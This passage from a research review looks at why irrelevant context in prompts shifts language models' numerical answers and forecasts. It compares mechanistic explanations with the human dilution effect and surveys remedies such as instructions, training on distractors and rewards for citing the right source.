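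The language of the biographies fits this pattern. As models wrote more of the content, the biographies became more positive and subjective, often mentioning love, pride, family and community but rarely hardship. Li and colleagues think this optimism skews the simulated opinions, though they did not test the idea by, for example, writing gloomier biographies. The direction of the skew also depends on the model. Yi-34B, which was outside their main set of six, leaned strongly to the right when simulating the 2020 election.

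Simulating more voters doesn't reduce the error when every biography nudges its voter the same way. Random shifts from a change in wording would mostly cancel over a state's 1,000 voters, but shifts in the same direction move the state's total by their full average.

### The dilution effect in people

Irrelevant personal details also weaken the effect of useful ones on people's predictions, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people predicted very different grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31. When the description also mentioned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, the predictions moved towards the average.

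Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, replicated the dilution effect with 160 undergraduates, who knew that the average grade was about 3.0. When told only how many hours a student studied, they predicted grades 0.575 away from that average. When they also read that the student was cheerful, honest or an occasional tennis player, the gap shrank to 0.315. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades.

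Participants who expected to explain their judgements in an interview afterwards thought about the evidence in more complex ways, and their predictions moved further toward the average, from 0.62 away to 0.11. One decided that the cheerful student must be superficial, and another that someone who plays sport must have plenty of energy. The psychiatric scores came with similar reasoning about vegetables and driving licences. Claude Opus 4's grade predictions are an even closer parallel, because they followed study hours less as its reasoning budget grew.

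Psychologists disagree about the cause of the dilution effect. Nisbett and colleagues argued that irrelevant details make a person seem less like the typical lazy or hard-working student. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, report two experiments that fit this account. Added details could weaken the prediction, leave it unchanged or make it more extreme, depending on how typical they were of the category. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the assumption that people mention things because they are relevant.

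Extra detail shifts people's and models' predictions in different directions. Dilution moves predictions towards the average, whichever side they start on. Li and colleagues' simulated voters moved towards one party, even in states where that took them further from the real result. In Lu and Zhang's test, news raised the average forecasts of both small models to nearly 50%. This moved them towards the middle of the scale but away from the average outcome, since only 15% of the events happened. The human experiments can't show whether dilution pulls predictions towards the middle of the scale or towards the average, because the participants' instructions gave both the same value. The direction of any shift can't be determined from the psychiatric study. Cao and colleagues did not publish the average forecasts needed to tell whether customer details pulled purchase predictions towards a typical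 gap between purchases.

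## Evidence on why extra text shifts a numerical answer

Extra text could shift a numerical answer in at least five ways. It could leave less attention for the numbers that matter, make its own words more likely to appear in the answer, or shift the model's internal estimate of how large the quantity is. The model could also treat every detail as evidence, or change its answer a little whenever anything in the prompt changes. These effects may occur together, but different kinds of text should trigger them, so experiments can partly separate them.

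### Attention spread thinner or drawn away

Cao and colleagues attributed the errors in purchase timing to diverted attention, but they relied on a model's written reasoning, which is weak evidence, and did not measure attention weights. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare quantities, such as the lengths of two rivers, and read a sample of the reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote. In many cases, the model seemed to choose an answer before retrieving any numbers, then wrote numbers that only justified that answer.

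The softmax formula does show how attention could run short. Take one attention head, meaning one of the parallel attention operations in a layer. Suppose it gives each of the milk household's four gaps a score of 3 and each of n background tokens a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the gaps' share of the attention weight is

$$\frac{4e^3}{4e^3+n}\approx\frac{80.3}{80.3+n}$$

With 20 background tokens, the gaps hold 80% of the weight. With 400 they hold 17%, and the head passes on mostly background.

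Training can offset this by teaching the head to give the gaps higher scores. If the head scored each gap 6 instead of 3, the gaps would hold 80% of the weight even among 400 background tokens. The score has to rise by only 3 for every twentyfold increase in background text to keep the same share, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Models learn from long documents in which the next word often depends on a few earlier ones, so training favours heads that score those words highly enough. A model also has hundreds or thousands of heads, and a few that keep most of their weight on the gaps may be enough.

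*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether sharper attention would help 15 models judge whether a letter matched a target earlier in a sequence. The researchers sharpened the attention weights of the top three heads by dividing their scores by a number below 1, such as 0.5, before the softmax. This barely helped. Dividing by 2, which flattens the weights, lowered d′, a measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches, by a median of 0.32. The heads were therefore already about as sharp as they needed to be.

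When the models missed a match, their attention was usually on the right letter. Removing the interference that other letters had left in the model's internal state helped more than sharpening the attention did. So extra text may do harm even when the important attention heads are well focused, although matching letters is very different from forecasting purchases.

A more serious possibility is that particular tokens in the extra text draw attention. If four of the 20 background tokens are numbers from the customer's history, and the head scores them 3 as well, the gaps' share of attention falls from 80% to 45%. Lowering it that far with neutral tokens would take about 76 extra ones. In the memory task, when models wrongly accepted a lure (a letter that resembled a match), their attention was nearly always off target.

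In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues measured attention to distractors in one small model, Qwen3 4B. They used problems of the same type as Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting ones. One mentions a cat and a dog, then adds a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. Strong attention to the irrelevant sentence was far more common when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

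This comparison can't show whether the extra attention caused the mistake or resulted from it, because a model that has started to calculate with the 46% has to attend to the sentence again to copy the number. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model may attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it.

### What attention weights can show

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Some argue that the weights at least limit what can have influenced the answer, because a head can pass on only what it attends to. Others reply that a large weight on a token has little effect if its value vector is small or irrelevant. By the middle layers, a token's vector also holds information from other tokens, so attention to "milk" may fetch information about the gaps.

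In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes separated how much a head reads from what it does with the reading. They took problems that Llama 3.3 70B had got wrong because of a statement that looked like a condition, and found the point where its solution was about to start using the statement's number. In simplified notation, a head's effect on starting that sentence is

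$$\text{effect}_h=\sum_{p\in C}\alpha_h[p]\,w_h[p]$$

where C is the set of tokens in the irrelevant statement, α is the head's attention weight on token p, and w is how far the information from that token raises (or lowers) the score of the sentence's first word. A head with a large α still lowers the chance of the mistake if w is negative.

In layers 23 to 36 of the model's 80, they found 163 heads whose attention to the statement pushed the model towards using it and 134 whose attention pushed the model away from using it. Both groups would look distracted on an attention map like Lee and colleagues'.

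The researchers then gathered stronger evidence by changing the heads' output and checking the answers. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed away from the mistake corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the 163 that pushed towards it corrected 33%, and doubling 135 random heads from other layers corrected 19%. The 33% is less surprising given that those 163 heads also do much of the model's ordinary work. When the researchers switched them off on problems without distractors that the model normally solved, its accuracy fell to 6%, so the heads involved in distraction are largely the ones that plan the solution.

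Another way to test a head is to stop it from reading certain tokens. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) did this with Qwen3 14B, on a task where the model reads notes and chooses among many possible codes. It removed chosen positions from one head's softmax, let the head's weights readjust over the remaining tokens, and left every other head unchanged. It found that the heads did act through the text they attended to, but that most of the decision's dependence on an earlier mention in the notes ran through other paths. Even a correct account of one head can therefore leave out most of the cause.

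Nobody has run either kind of test on purchase forecasts. Diverted attention could still explain why extra text shifts those forecasts, but a map of the attention weights would not be enough to establish that.

### Words in the prompt become likelier in the answer

A model can also favour a word simply because the word has already appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave five models, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama, a factual question preceded by a fact of the same type, an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". In every model, the word from the preceding text became more probable as an answer. Its probability typically rose 10- to 100-fold, from between 0.00001 and 0.001.

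False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" as Greece's continent more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". A related fact sometimes made the right answer more likely too. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top responses included "love" and "football". When the prompt first said that Russian is the main language in Russia, its top responses were about Spanish.

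The researchers then looked for the heads responsible. They gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads an adjustable switch and trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. The next table shows the effect on test questions not used in the search. A logit is the score a model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a gap of d between two logits makes one token e^d times as likely as the other.

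| Measure | All heads on, no distractor | All heads on, distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit gap, correct minus distracting answer | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting answer | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |
| Average rank of the correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distractor cut the correct answer's advantage from roughly 47,000 to 1 down to 2,200 to 1, and switching off the heads removed the effect. Because the researchers changed only the heads, this is causal evidence, unlike Lee and colleagues' attention comparison. But the correct answer ranked first in all four conditions, so on capital cities the distractor made a wrong answer more likely but never ranked it first. Switching off the heads also more than offset the distractor's effect, since the correct answer's advantage with a distractor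 ended up larger than the original model's advantage without one.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap. They tested 19 types of fact on the same model, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost advantage each set of heads restored:

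$$R=\frac{\text{logit gap regained by switching heads off}}{\text{logit gap lost to the distractor}}$$

A set of 80 heads chosen from a mixture of all the types had an average R of 1.46, slightly better than sets chosen for the type being tested (1.40). Of these 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one type-specific set. Heads that the type-specific searches rarely selected restored almost nothing (0.08). Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They counted only cases where the distractor had clearly weakened the correct answer. These were about three quarters of all cases, but only half of the cases involving attributes such as colour and size.

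In purchase timing, copying numbers from the prompt could help or hurt, depending on the numbers. A medium-context prompt contains the mean and median of the past gaps, which are good forecasts of the next gap. A high-context prompt adds numbers such as "two days ago" and "three years", which are poor forecasts. Copying would fit the finding that medium context helped and high context hurt.

If this explanation is right, forecasts should exactly match the added numbers more often than when the prompt leaves those numbers out, which researchers could check from the outputs alone. Harm from details that contain no numbers would count against the explanation. Both studies used one-word facts and fairly small models, and nobody has tested whether the same heads affect a forecast that the model writes digit by digit or reasons about first.

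### Irrelevant numbers shift the sense of size

A number in the prompt could also pull the answer towards itself without being copied. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion.

The researchers first trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a quantity from a language model's internal state. For example, a probe might learn to predict a person's birth year from the model's state after a question about that person. They then tested each probe on other quantities. A probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years more accurately than a probe trained on birth years did. The two years are closely related in reality, but some pairs of quantities were more strongly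 related inside the models than in the real data. This suggests that the models represent different quantities partly along shared directions, so a number about one thing could disturb the estimate of another.

To test that, Takagi and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the area of Sapporo?" after up to eight questions about other places with their answers. In their example, the four earlier answers lie between 120 and 135, while Sapporo covers about 1,100 square kilometres. They asked 1,000 questions for each of six attributes and measured how closely the model's output O followed the mean of the example answers, M, after allowing for the true answer, A:

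$$r(O,M\mid A)=\frac{r_{OM}-r_{OA}\,r_{MA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{OA}^2)(1-r_{MA}^2)}}$$

Each r on the right is an ordinary rank correlation between two of the three quantities. If the outputs correlate at 0.8 with the truth and 0.3 with the example mean, and the example mean correlates at 0.1 with the truth, the result is 0.37. A model that ignored the examples would score about zero.

In all four models, the correlation rose with the number of examples, and it was higher in the smaller models. In the probes, the models' internal estimate also moved with the example answers, most strongly in the middle layers for Llama and with a later peak for Qwen. The link between that estimate and the final output was weaker, especially in the larger models. The irrelevant numbers seem to affect the larger models' internal estimates but often not their answers.

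Lehmann and colleagues found a similar difference by size in models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models could often estimate two rivers' lengths accurately enough to identify the longer one, but still chose the wrong river. The order in which the question mentioned the rivers was the strongest misleading cue. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the longer river was in the position it tended to choose. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own estimates when those estimates were accurate, while the smallest models showed no such pattern.

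Takagi and colleagues' examples were somewhat relevant, because four earlier areas between 120 and 135 give some idea of the unit and the kind of place listed. It is therefore reasonable for an answer to move a little towards them. The same tendency helped in Gema and colleagues' grade predictions, where other students' real grades lowered every model's error. The probe results are also correlational, because the researchers did not alter the internal estimate to see whether the answer changed too.

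If this explanation holds for purchase timing, large numbers in the customer details should raise forecasts and small ones should lower them, even when no forecast matches an added number exactly. If forecasts moved the same way regardless of the size of the numbers, the explanation would fail. GPT-4o and the other models in that study are probably much larger than the ones Takagi and colleagues tested, so the effect may be weaker in them.

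### Every detail read as evidence

Most writers put things in a prompt because they matter, and a model trained on their writing may learn to use whatever it finds there. This explanation concerns what the text means to the model, and it works through the same Bayesian logic as a good forecast. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), a study of predictions from online shopping data, describes a model's prediction as an average over possible environments e, weighted by how likely each one seems. Written out for a case x, that is

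$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid x]=\sum_e P(e\mid x)\,p(x,e)$$

Context C changes the prediction by changing the weight on each possibility e from P(e | x) to P(e | x, C). Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that a milk buyer is a regular who will return after 7 days, and a 10% probability that the buyer is lapsing and will return after 20. Its forecast is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.3 days. The prompt then adds that the household usually orders in the evening. The model treats this as a sign of a busy family that skips shops, and lowers the 90% to 70%. The forecast rises to 10.9 days, although evening ordering may not help predict when the household will next buy milk.

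A string of invented words is no more likely to appear in a prompt about a lapsing buyer than in one about a regular buyer, so it should not change the weights. Under this explanation, plausible details should do harm and nonsense should do very little. According to the shopping study, a shift in the average prediction is not necessarily a mistake, because real context can indicate which environment the data came from.

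Qu and Gomes's test materials allow a direct check. For each problem they wrote three kinds of added sentence, matched in length to one another:

- filler with no digits;
- filler with the same digits as the misleading statement, in a sentence that has no bearing on the calculation;
- the misleading statement itself, which they picked because it was plausible enough to distract.

The difference between one version and the next shows how much each component lowers performance. The table gives the drop in percentage points when the models reasoned step by step.

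| Model | Neutral text alone | Adding digits | Making the sentence plausible | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

In all three models, most of the loss came from the apparent meaning of the added sentence. Digits had a smaller effect, possibly because the models copied them or because the digits shifted the general size of the answer. Extra length had almost no effect, but the added sentences were short.

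The researchers also traced where the error forms inside Llama 3.3 70B. They took problems that the model solved with the filler but failed with the misleading statement, and replaced its internal representation of the failed version with that of the solved version, one layer at a time. Doing this before layer 22 fully restored the correct answer's probability. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, so the error had formed between those layers. In ordinary problems, the model uses those layers to work out which operations to perform.

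Switching off all 297 heads described above produced the same kind of failure. Two raters, who didn't know which heads were off, read 60 of the resulting mistakes and agreed that 91% were wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when random heads were off. Yang and colleagues also found that distracted models mostly chose the wrong facts and seldom miscalculated with the right ones. Akimitsu's economics problems are consistent with this, since the red herrings changed the reasoning but left the answers coherent.

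Reading details as evidence and attending to them are compatible explanations, because a model has to attend to a detail before it can use it. The attention heads Qu and Gomes describe may be how a plausible statement gets into the plan.

Extra text can lower accuracy even when it offers no evidence about the question. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, adding Shakespeare's plays to science questions cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by about 20 points, apparently because the model reasoned for less time. Lee and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning in their benchmark was related to the added text's similarity to the question but had little to do with the text's length. Long unrelated text must therefore sometimes do harm in a way that doesn't depend on similarity.

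### Any change to the prompt moves the answer

A model's answer depends on every token, so any added text might move it slightly, whatever the text says. If so, answers should change in both directions, as Zhang and colleagues found when they put invented words before exam questions. Most answers hardly moved, and 88.3% of the total change came from the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most.

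The researchers also checked whether badly written questions caused the shifts. Three judge models rated each question for ambiguity, and the ratings were unrelated to how much the answers moved. The size of the shifts correlated modestly with a model's own uncertainty (0.21 after correcting for shared sampling noise). Instability also tended to grow with length in tests of 10 to 10,000 tokens.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest one reason why more text could make answers less stable. They added up to ten lookalike distractors to a question and measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with each distractor. Qu and Gomes provide further evidence that answers are fragile, since doubling random heads with no special role still corrected 19% of the mistakes.

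On exam questions, answers that change from wrong to right mostly offset those that change from right to wrong, but shifts in a numerical forecast do not cancel out this way. If the true gap is 7 days and a model forecasts 7, a shift of 2 days in either direction adds 2 days of error. If the model forecasts 5, the same shift gives an error of 0 or 4 days, which averages 2, the same as before. Random shifts that average zero and are unrelated to the original error can never reduce the expected absolute error, and usually increase it. A prompt that only made forecasts more variable would therefore look harmful in a study of purchase timing.

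The published squared errors show how large the shifts would have to be. If they are unrelated to the original errors, the squared errors add:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{high}}^2=\text{RMSE}_{\text{medium}}^2+\sigma^2$$

where σ is the typical size of a shift. GPT-4o's RMSE on Instacart rose from 28.56 to 31.05 days between medium and high context, which gives a σ of about 12 days. On the proprietary data, the same calculation gives 9.5 days. For a household that buys milk about once a week, a forecast that moves by 10 days because of a few lines about the customer has not just been nudged. Random shifts may explain part of the rise in error, but probably not all of GPT-4o's. They also can't explain why medium context, which changed the prompt too, usually reduced the error.

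### Which explanation fits which finding

In the table, a dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Finding | Attention spread thinner | Attention drawn away | Prompt words likelier | Sense of size shifted | Details read as evidence | Any change matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short filler without digits does almost no harm | – | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | – |
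| 10,000 tokens of invented words flip answers both ways but barely change the average | Conflicts | – | – | – | Partly fits | Fits |
| The same filler with digits costs 2 to 7 points more | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | – |
| A plausible statement with the same digits costs 12 to 23 points more again | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| Example answers pull numerical answers towards them, more in small models | – | – | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
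| Unrelated plays shorten reasoning and lower accuracy | Fits | – | – | – | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Customer details raise purchase-timing errors | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

For word problems, the best supported explanation is that models read the extra details as evidence, probably because those details draw their attention. The copying explanation has the cleanest causal test, but only on one-word facts. A shifted sense of size is the only explanation that researchers have measured on estimates of a quantity. The purchase-timing study can't settle the question because every explanation predicts its result, as the last row shows.

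### An experiment for purchase timing

The missing experiment would start from the medium-context prompt, with its past intervals, product description and statistics, and give each household four further versions:

- with neutral filler as long as the customer details but without digits;
- with filler of the same length that contains the details' numbers in sentences unrelated to shopping;
- with another household's details, as a swapped-context control;
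- with the household's own details.

If the extra text dilutes the model's attention, all four versions should raise the error by about the same amount. If the model copies the added numbers, or if they shift its sense of size, only the digit-free filler should be harmless. The forecasts would distinguish these two explanations, because copying would make them match the added numbers, while a shifted sense of size would move them up or down with those numbers. If the model treats the details as evidence, both kinds of filler should do little harm, but the two sets of customer details should change the forecasts a lot. Another household's details should be worse than the household's own if the real ones contain information the model can partly use.

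If any change to the prompt matters, all four versions should move the forecasts, but in no consistent direction. To measure that, the researchers would need several answers to every prompt, including the unchanged one, so they could subtract the variation that occurs without added text. They would also need to publish the average forecast for each version.

Switching off heads requires a model whose weights are public, so this test can't be run on GPT-4o. The researchers could search for copying heads as Niu and colleagues did, using prompts from some households with the irrelevant numbers as distractors, and then test the heads on other households. They would also have to switch off the same heads under the medium prompt, and compare the results with those for an equal number of random heads. If copying is responsible, the error with customer details should fall to the medium prompt's level,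 and the medium prompt's error should not change. If both errors rise, the heads are also needed for reading the past intervals, just as the heads Qu and Gomes found were needed for ordinary problems.

The original test probably had enough cases to reveal a difference in MAE of about 0.3 days if each household's errors are similar under every version, so this test would not need to be much larger. The four text versions would also work on commercial models, which matters because an open model might not show the original effect.

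## Trials of remedies

A remedy that works is also evidence about the cause. If models misuse background text because they assume everything in a prompt matters, telling them that some of it may be irrelevant should help. If the errors arise when a language model has to write the number itself, having another program write it should help. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on word problems and time series rather than purchase timing.

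### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies on word problems to which they had added one irrelevant sentence each. The simplest was an instruction at the top of the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The others were a worked example that itself contained an irrelevant sentence, and a majority vote over 20 answers to the same problem. The table gives results in percent for code-davinci-002 with step-by-step reasoning. The last column is the share of the 100 original problems that the model solved no matter which sentence the researchers added.

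| Prompt | Accuracy with an added sentence | Solved every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 72.4 | 6 |
| With the instruction | 77.8 | 15 |
| With a distractor in the worked example | 76.8 | 14 |
| With both | 78.1 | 17 |
| Majority vote, no instruction | 88.1 | 30 |

The model scored 95.0% without an added sentence. Adding one lowered its score by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered 5.4 of them. The words "Solve grade school math problems" made little difference by themselves, so the gain came from telling the model it could ignore information. This fits the explanation that models treat every detail as evidence by default.

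Voting helped much more, cutting the loss to 7.9 points. The right answer was among the 20 answers for 99.7% of the problems, so the added sentence had usually made the right solution less likely without ruling it out. For forecasts, the closest equivalent to voting is taking the median of repeated answers, as Gruver and colleagues did. A median reduces random scatter but can't correct a shift that all the answers share.

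Worked examples are less dependable. When Shi and colleagues replaced their one short example with four longer ones, accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 60.3% to 66.3%. On problems with an added sentence and more than two steps, it fell from 76.0% to 70.6%, even with the instruction. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), putting irrelevant numbers into all the worked examples cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a set of complex problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions changed by less than 3 points. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual test, eight examples raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on problems with irrelevant context by more than 5 points, with no clear difference between examples with and without irrelevant text. The researchers ran this test on only one model because the others often did worse with examples than without.

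### Listing the facts before solving

Xu and colleagues, who expanded school problems into long stories, suspected that narrative crowds the important facts out of a model's working memory. They prompted the model to list the known conditions and the goal before solving the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the longest problems rose from 64.4% to 69.8%. But the prompt also helped on the short originals, so only about half of that gain is specific to long stories. The table gives the gain in percentage points over plain step-by-step prompting.

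| Model | Gain on original problems | Gain on longest problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The prompt did not reduce the effect of the added narrative on Claude 3 Opus. It improved Gemini Pro's results only on the long problems, and the model's score still fell 15.5 points from the shortest to the longest versions, compared with 20.3 points without the prompt.

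A prompt that asks the model to list a problem's conditions can also preserve a distractor. The remark that five kiwis were smaller than average contains a number, so a model following the prompt would probably list it. On Shi and colleagues' problems, where the added sentence often looks like a condition, the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by only 1.25 points.

Song and Tavanapong (2024) found the largest effect of any prompt in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*. They added irrelevant information to 300 problems from each of four public sets. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by more than 12% on average with each of four established prompting methods, but by about 1.9% with their own "noise reduction" prompt. A smaller drop doesn't guarantee a higher final score, because the method may have been less accurate to begin with.

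In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues tested a prompt designed to help models find relevant passages in a long input, using three open reasoning models and eleven datasets. The published averages, which are harmonic means, change by between −27% and +128%. With arithmetic means, the prompt changed the two Qwen models' scores by at most 1.2 points for any kind of added text. The small DeepSeek model gained 6.4 points with lookalike text and 3.5 with random documents, but lost 3.2 with random chats.

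Reasoning models already use reasoning to decide what is relevant, which may be why a prompt added so little. Three automatic methods that rewrite prompts or keep notes between tasks also helped little. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes deleted information the task needed. A language model did the cleaning, so it could make the same mistakes as the model it was helping.

Putting the question after the added text was a simple change that did help. When the question came first and random chats followed, models tended to answer the last chat message instead. Chatziveroglou and colleagues put the question first, so the order may explain part of the large losses they found.

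### Training on cluttered problems

Xu and colleagues also trained open models on lengthened problems. One version of each model was trained on about 38,500 solutions to ordinary problems, and another on those plus 26,400 solutions to problems that GPT-4 Turbo had lengthened once. On the longest test problems, the extra training raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 39.0% to 48.1% and Mistral 7B's from 56.8% to 63.7%. Their accuracy on the original problems rose by 1 point or less, so the benefit was specific to long problems, unlike much of the benefit from the prompt. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the lengthened training problems and the lengthened test problems, so the models may have partly learned its style. On Shi and colleagues' problems, the gains for three sizes of Llama 2 were 4.0, 2.3 and 0.5 points.

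Yang and colleagues varied the number of distractors in training. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems with up to 15 steps, then tested it on problems of similar length and longer ones. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the model got every step right.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, none | 16–22 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, none |
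| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Moderate | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training with many distractors removed nearly all of the damage they caused on problems of lengths seen in training, without hurting performance on clean problems. Training with few distractors made the model worse on clean problems. The training and test sentences came from the same templates, and the researchers trained only this one tiny model.

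A further trial added a search guided by a second model, trained to distinguish valid partial solutions from those containing distractors or arithmetic errors. The main model repeatedly proposes several next steps, the second model scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search continues from the best ones. On the longer problems, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.3 percentage points. The model trained with moderate distractors gained the most, rising from 7.2% to 13.5%.

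That 6.29-point gain is weak evidence of resistance to distraction. Distractors lower the same model's score by less than 3 points on the longer problems, so most of the gain must come from better handling of long calculations. On problems of familiar length, distractors lowered the score of the model trained without them by 46 points, and the search recovered only 0.5 of those points.

### Rewarding the use of the right source

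Lee and colleagues' own remedy is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finding the useful text as well as for answering correctly. Their training questions come with various mixtures of distractors and a hint, a passage that helps with the question but never gives the answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

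The ordinary reward gives a point for a correct answer. The additional reward requires the model to copy or paraphrase the helpful passage into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compares that part with the true hint and answers yes or no.

Suppose a model writes three answers. One quotes the right passage and is correct, one is a lucky guess, and one quotes a distractor and is wrong. The ordinary reward scores them 1, 1 and 0, so training encourages the lucky guess as much as the well-founded answer. If quoting the right passage earns another point, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and only the well-founded answer is above the average of 1.

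The table shows ordinary means over the eleven datasets, recalculated from the published scores.

| Model and added text | Untrained | Reward for the answer only | Reward for answer and source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, random documents | 46.6 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, random chats | 43.0 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, lookalike text | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, random documents | 36.2 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
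| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, random chats | 37.2 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, lookalike text | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, random documents | 52.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, random chats | 53.7 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, lookalike text | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Rewarding the answer alone raised scores by 3.3 points on average, and rewarding the source as well added another 2.3. The second reward helped in all nine rows of results, though by only a few tenths of a point in one. As training went on, distractors misled the model's reasoning less often. This decline supports the view that distracted models fail mainly by choosing the wrong facts.

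Two problems make the published gains look larger than they are. The paper reports that training with both rewards raises Qwen3 4B's average score with random documents by 55%, to 55.5. That average is a harmonic mean, which can't exceed the ordinary mean of 51.0. Recalculating it from the scores gives 44.7, a 25% improvement. The untrained model also starts from a surprisingly low level. On the AIME mathematics competition with random documents, it scores 18.7 in this comparison but 60.0 in the paper's main benchmark, and the trained model scores 28.8. The DeepSeek model's starting scores match in both places, so its gains are more reliable.

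Fine-tuning on written answers from the same collection lowered the ordinary mean in seven of the nine comparisons. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training damages skills the models already had. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned models did better, perhaps because their test problems closely resembled the training ones, while Lee and colleagues tested theirs on eleven very different tasks.

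Source rewards require someone to know which passage is useful, but nobody can label a household's evening orders as useful or useless for predicting its next milk purchase. Ram and colleagues use a reward that needs no such labels. Their system feeds a language model's rough forecast into a numerical network, and they reward the language model according to how much its forecast improves the network's.

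### Correcting a numerical forecast

Language models can also correct a forecast made by another program. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models a numerical program's forecasts for the Context is Key tasks and told them to change only the parts that the text affected. Six versions of the method combined three numerical programs with two ways of correcting a forecast. The language model corrected either only the median or each of the program's sample forecasts separately.

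The table gives the benchmark's error score, where lower is better. Lag-Llama, the most accurate of the three programs, scored 0.382 by itself.

| Model | Writes the whole forecast | Corrects Lag-Llama's samples | Best of the six versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.543 | 0.426 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.201 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
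| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.162 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.130 | 0.110 |

Correction beat direct forecasting for 13 of the 17 models, but that figure uses the best of six versions for each model, chosen after the results were known. Correcting Lag-Llama's samples, one fixed version, beat direct forecasting for 11. The models that were already accurate gained little or did worse, probably because a poor starting forecast pulled them away from their own better one. Kim and colleagues' market prices were a much better starting point, and GPT-5.1 improved when told to begin from them.

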